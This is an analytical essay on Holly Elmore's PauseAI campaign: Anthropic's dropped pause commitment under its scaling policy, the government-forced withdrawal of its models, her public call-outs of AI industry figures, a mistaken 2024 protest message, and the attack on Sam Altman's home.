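Anthropic's promises offer another test of its intentions. The best case for them is *RSPs are pauses done right* (Hubinger, 2023), by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the first responsible scaling policy (RSP). He welcomed pause campaigning but thought it lacked a concrete policy. He proposed that companies commit in advance to stop scaling up their models when tests found particular dangerous abilities, and to resume only after meeting specified safety targets. Governments would then turn these commitments into law. Eventually a company would have to stop unless it understood its model well enough to rule out hidden dangerous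 aims.

Hubinger expected companies to accept this more readily than an immediate pause, because they would give up possible future profits instead of present ones. He told people who wanted a pause to write their conditions for ending it into an RSP. In a later exchange, a reviewer wrote that voluntary policies seemed unlikely to make companies pause until they reached a reasonable level of safety. Hubinger replied that government regulation had been the second step of his plan all along.

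Elmore says Anthropic has since dropped its commitments twice. Anthropic (2023) described its first policy as a public commitment to a framework that would "evolve over time". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* highlighted the promise to pause scaling or delay releases whenever the company could not comply with the required safety procedures. The changelog in the current policy lists the later changes.

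| Version | Some of the changes | Promise to stop without adequate safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Introduces AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models | Made |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Allows six months between full assessments instead of three; signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own now lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards | Kept |
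| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic develops models at the level below | Kept |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires the third level of security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Kept |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry; adds regular risk reports | Dropped |

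Elmore is right that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms this but adds that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. Elmore's word "twice" is too strong if she means the central promise, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The 2024 rewrite did loosen several specific requirements, so she has a point about those.

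In its explanation, Anthropic (2026) said that tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards required at higher levels. It could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

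These reasons are honest, but they damage Hubinger's case. A promise to stop matters most when the safeguards are too hard to provide, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected to reach that point. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises a delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. If a careless competitor is close behind, Anthropic promises only to strongly consider a pause.

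Anthropic had warned in its first policy that the policy would change, so changing it was not in itself a breach. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter said that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, shares Elmore's complaint even though she has criticized him too. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

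Elmore's claim to Shapira that Anthropic makes employees sign non-disparagement agreements like the ones OpenAI used is also out of date. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that Anthropic used to have secret agreements of this kind, which he thought was bad, but had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones. Under the current RSP, any non-disparagement clause must leave people free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists.

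### Have insiders had the influence they hoped for?

In 2023 Elmore predicted that working with AI companies would not give safety advocates the influence they hoped for. The end of Anthropic's pause promise supports that prediction. Anthropic admits that its thresholds failed to create much agreement about the risks and that governments have moved slowly.

Insiders have had some successes, though. Anthropic says the RSP led it to build better filters against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since started to require companies to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic is judging its own policy when it credits the RSP for the filters, and other people also worked for those laws, but these successes are more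 than Elmore's prediction would suggest.

Even so, these successes concern safeguards and disclosure, not the decision to keep building more powerful models. Anthropic's explanation for dropping its promise also supports her broader case. If no company can stop alone, then someone has to stop them all at once, which is what she wants a treaty to do.

### The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

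On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Elmore supported the withdrawal, though she thought export controls were an odd way to do it and would have liked the government to treat OpenAI's latest model the same way. She was glad to see elected officials assert their authority, and said that people who had believed nothing could stop a technology now saw that the White House could. She also argued that if a model is as dangerous as Anthropic says, the company shouldn't release it.

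Shapira objected that he did not think Fable, one of Anthropic's newest models, would bring civilisation to the brink of disaster. He expected it to help computer security defenders more than attackers, especially since defenders had been given a head start. He feared a future superintelligence rather than these models, and saw no reason to throw away useful tools that people already had.

Elmore replied that a few days without incident after a release prove little, since someone might still get around the safeguards and use the model to plan a biological attack. She also thought governments need practice at turning back, which they may never learn if they always wait until the danger is great enough. Shapira accepted that people should get used to going without a model even when it seems safe.

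The withdrawal was practice for a pause even if Fable was harmless, but only limited practice. It lasted less than three weeks and applied to one company. It also took finished models out of use, whereas Elmore's treaty would have to stop companies from training new ones.

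## Does publicly shaming insiders help her cause?

Elmore's criticism of the AI companies has become more personal. In April 2025, in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, she wrote that people who joined these companies hoping to influence them were deluded and should quit. That November she called Joe Carlsmith a sellout, which she says began her "call-out phase". When Robert Wright interviewed her for NonZero Newsletter in February 2026, her call-out campaign was one of the main subjects.

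Elmore told Shapira that if she politely asks an Anthropic employee whether they have considered the risks, she expects a practised answer about how long they have thought about AI safety. She thinks blunt criticism might instead make the person examine why they took the job, and that good people will care more about the consequences of their work than about the insult. Onlookers may have assumed that everyone respects the person she is criticising, and may feel freer to doubt them once somebody else has. She also suspects that Anthropic makes some decisions to keep its employees happy, and that hiring someone as well liked as Carlsmith reassured colleagues. If so, criticising him could put pressure on the company even if nobody resigned.

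In *On callouts pt 2*, a June 2026 blog post, Elmore wrote that everyone she had called out had already consciously chosen to side with an AI company. This is hard to reconcile with her hope of making them look inside themselves, since people who chose knowingly have less to discover. Her case for callouts then depends more on how they affect onlookers.

### "Toxic charity"

Elmore refuses to give people in the industry the benefit of the doubt, because she thinks the industry depends on it. Onlookers who wait for proof of bad intentions can put off acting until it is too late. She uses "toxic charity" to mean a norm against stating reasonable inferences about someone's motives when the inferences are uncertain or the person would deny them. She told Shapira that people lie and companies misrepresent their intentions, and that this norm helps them hide it.

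Shapira thinks it is fair and useful for Elmore to tell someone that joining an AI company is wrong, which she can do without knowing what they are thinking. He objects when she guesses at their psychology. People can behave the same way for opposite reasons, so some of her guesses will be wrong, and people who notice may then ignore her moral argument.

Elmore and Shapira were discussing Dean Ball, a policy writer who had recently joined OpenAI. Elmore had criticised him for saying in an interview that he would side with "the West Coast" if he had to choose between AI companies usurping power from the US government and the government "sort of taking over the world". She took this as support for a coup. Shapira thought Ball might only have meant that private companies do some things better than governments. Listeners can check both interpretations against the interview. But Elmore had also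 said that Ball would rather have worked at Anthropic, and when Shapira pointed out that she could not know this, she agreed that she was speculating.

Elmore is right that people can judge someone's motives without a confession. Courts infer intent all the time, and a reader can reasonably trust someone less for owning shares in a company they praise. But those inferences depend on evidence that other people can examine. Elmore said that only Ball would know whether her guesses about him were right, so onlookers have only her confidence to go on. She has also turned off replies on Twitter because the arguments were wearing her down, which is understandable but makes it harder for her readers to see an answer.

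Accusations about conduct are easier to test. Elmore called a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize a sellout and a traitor, and he complained that she had done so simply because he started an AI company. Someone on the EA Forum replied that the charge was that he had accepted money for AI safety research and was allegedly using the results to speed up AI. The commenter did not know which results Mechanize was using, but people could find that out.

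### Falling out with allies

According to Shapira, Zvi Mowshowitz has said on podcasts that he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%. His newsletter reviews new models in detail, and Elmore objects that he warns about them while gushing about how much he enjoys using them. She thinks a critic who finds something dangerous in a model and then keeps using it teaches readers that nothing needs to change. She calls this informal regulatory capture and compares him to a bank regulator whose office is in the bank and whose friends all work there.

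Her main evidence is an exchange with Mowshowitz from around the time Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, in February 2026. Anthropic was also refusing the Pentagon's demand to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Mowshowitz had taken Anthropic's side. Elmore asked when he would write about the dropped promise, and remembers him answering, "When they have a minute to breathe." She thought he was treating Anthropic as a friend.

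A less suspicious explanation is that Mowshowitz may have been occupied with other news. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* described the policy change as buried among that week's news. In *AI #158*, Mowshowitz wrote that the dispute had "spun completely out of control" and that this was his worst week in quite a while, "maybe ever". He then criticised Anthropic for breaking its promises, reaching much the same conclusion as Elmore, but later than she wanted. She could still be right that his enthusiasm for Claude weakens his warnings, but she can argue that without a theory about his loyalties.

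Shapira remembers Mowshowitz posting that he was reaching his limit, and that the amount of criticism seemed high for someone in his role. Elmore said she had posted only three tweets and had misjudged how he would take them. She had wanted him to worry more about being part of the problem. Shapira asked why she had never criticized him, since he also praises Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and owns shares in AI companies. She said that investing was "playing with fire" but that his show does not promote new models. She accepted that she might be going easier on him because they had known each other for years.

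Elmore says Eliezer Yudkowsky also objected to the callouts, comparing her treatment of AI company employees to executing prisoners of war and telling her he was afraid of what she would do with power in his movement. She answered that they were not her prisoners, that they really were building AI, and that she was only using words. The comparison seems far too strong, but a movement that gets used to shaming its opponents may start treating its own members the same way, and Mowshowitz was closer to an ally than an opponent. Elmore says the conversation ended her relationship with Yudkowsky. PauseAI Global has since disendorsed the leadership of PauseAI US, also over attacks on people's character.

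### Does bluntness attract people or drive them away?

Effective altruists had argued with Elmore about this in late 2025, after she wrote on the EA Forum that they were tedious to deal with and that she was already beating them in argument. One reader, who was undecided about a pause and shared her concern about conflicts of interest, complained that she addressed all of them as "you", including people who might agree with her. Another critic said she was pushing away people who were still making up their minds, and told her to check whether her donors had come from her angry posts or her earlier, more substantive ones.

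Elmore accused the second critic of threatening not to care about AI danger because she had made them uncomfortable. She said people should care about the problem no matter how she treated them, and that PauseAI did not need them. Somebody else then pointed out that this critic had worked with a member of Elmore's team on a project arguing for grassroots outreach to Congress.

One commenter thought her tone would attract people who cared about AI but were tired of EA's professional culture, because it showed them that they could organise with someone outside that culture. Another praised her courage and integrity but had muted her on Twitter more than a year earlier because her posts had become more hostile and less careful.

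Elmore is right that AI is no less dangerous because she was rude. But a campaign depends on what people do, and some people stop listening when she is rude. The critic's suggestion about donors is good, and PauseAI US could extend it by asking new volunteers what brought them in and former supporters why they left. Elmore told Shapira that she still hears every day about people who come to PauseAI because they read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is evidence for explaining the danger, which she also does, rather than for shaming people.

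There is some evidence that the callouts affect onlookers. In *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interviewer recalls having felt, before seeing Elmore's one-word reply to Carlsmith, that he deserved at least some understanding. In the discussion of *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a reader who disagreed with her wrote that she "might basically be right". Both already followed the debate, so their reactions are weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

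The best evidence that shame works on insiders would be people who left an AI company, or turned down a job at one, and gave the criticism as a reason. Elmore did not offer Shapira any examples. Some people may have changed their plans without telling her, but without examples, the gains are harder to see than the losses among her allies.

### Holly's basilisk

Elmore has also tried to make people in the industry think about how others will judge them later. In *Holly's basilisk*, she imagines an AI disaster that frightens the world into a pause but leaves most people alive. She predicts that the public would then want the people responsible put on trial, perhaps at "the Berkeley trials". The name comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence tortures people who did not help build it. Elmore thinks some people fear being left out of a world run by superintelligence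 but never ask what would happen to them if humanity stopped it.

The developers could say they have broken no law. Elmore replies that the Nuremberg defendants said this too, and that the Allies tried them for crimes against humanity even though nobody had been prosecuted for such a crime before. She thinks the AI companies are supplying evidence against themselves by building technology they warn is dangerous, and by publicly asking for regulation while privately lobbying against it.

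Shapira thought campaigners should get a law passed so that people who break it afterwards are punished. He did not think retroactive punishment was important to the strategy. He also saw some connection between warning people of unexpectedly brutal consequences and vigilante justice, though he stressed that he was not accusing Elmore of supporting it. Elmore said she did not want vigilante justice. She had in mind an international process like Nuremberg, but said she was not advocating executions. She thought it would be just to imprison people who knowingly risked other people's lives, but she did not propose a particular law, and she expected that those who helped to fix the problem might avoid jail. Her main purpose was to persuade insiders to leave now.

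This is a shaky prediction. The Allies tried officials of a government they had defeated, whereas AI companies work with the governments that would have to prosecute them. The US Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Elmore would probably need the new kind of international trial she describes. The threat might even make a pause harder to get, because people who expect a pause to lead to their own trial have a reason to fight it or to hide evidence of danger, unless they trust the promise of leniency.

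### The February 2024 protest

Someone who accuses others in public needs to be careful with facts. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public services, and news followed that it was taking on the Pentagon as a client. Elmore, who had already planned a protest at OpenAI for 12 February, added a demand that the company stop working with the Pentagon. Her press release incorrectly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, which sets out its mission, rather than its usage policy.

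When she noticed the mistake, she spent hours tracking down the places where she had repeated it. She corrected the materials, added a note about the error, and told the protesters in their group chat. She kept the demand about the Pentagon.

Mikhail Samin, who attended the protest, thought the corrected message was still misleading. OpenAI had announced that it was working with the Pentagon's research agency on open-source cybersecurity tools and discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. Its policy still banned customers from using its services to develop weapons, and the old policy would not have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate military contract. The protest announcement did not describe the work, and Samin said three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because they thought OpenAI was helping the military. He had warned Elmore about this in January.

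Samin's complaint about the message is convincing, because most people who read that an AI company is working with the Pentagon will think of weapons. Elmore said she had been too close to the subject to see this, and that her proofreaders had missed it too. She could still have objected to any work with the military, but she needed to tell people what the work was.

It was harder to settle whether Elmore had meant to mislead anyone. Samin called the messaging deceptive and wavered on whether she had done this knowingly. Elmore was hurt, and said it was an honest mistake that she had tried hard to fix. Another forum user called the flyer significantly misleading but gave no opinion on her intentions. Elmore thanked this user for not "speculating on my motives", and said she felt chagrined but not attacked. This supports Shapira's distinction, since Elmore accepted criticism of what she had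 written much more readily than a guess about why she had written it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After the attempted firebombing in April 2026, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned all violence, intimidation and harassment, and described the 20-year-old suspect's contact with the group. He had joined its Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role and attended no events, and PauseAI banned him after the attack. One moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised investigators might need them.

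Goldman reports that one of his messages, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, the breakaway group. Stop AI says he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. She pointed to a 2024 documentary in which Elmore held a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence, but said Elmore was "raising the stakes about doom".

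Elmore called the attack horrible and said people were smearing her by linking her to it. She said PauseAI US vets its volunteers and the man had not got far enough to have any official role. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups like hers, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment.

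The suspect wrote few messages and had no role in PauseAI, so it is hard to blame its organisers, though warnings of extinction may have influenced him. But Weiss-Blatt's argument would apply to anyone who gives such warnings, including the heads of AI companies, and people cannot deal with a danger if nobody is allowed to describe it.

Callouts carry a more specific risk, because they direct anger at particular people. According to Transformer, police reportedly found a document in the suspect's backpack that listed other AI executives' names and home addresses. Nothing connects it to Elmore's posts. Still, she told Shapira that she had received frightening comments herself. She also said that if warnings about AI can inspire violence, so can the claim that she directed someone to commit it. That is a fair reply to Weiss-Blatt, but it also gives Elmore a reason to describe the people she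 names carefully.
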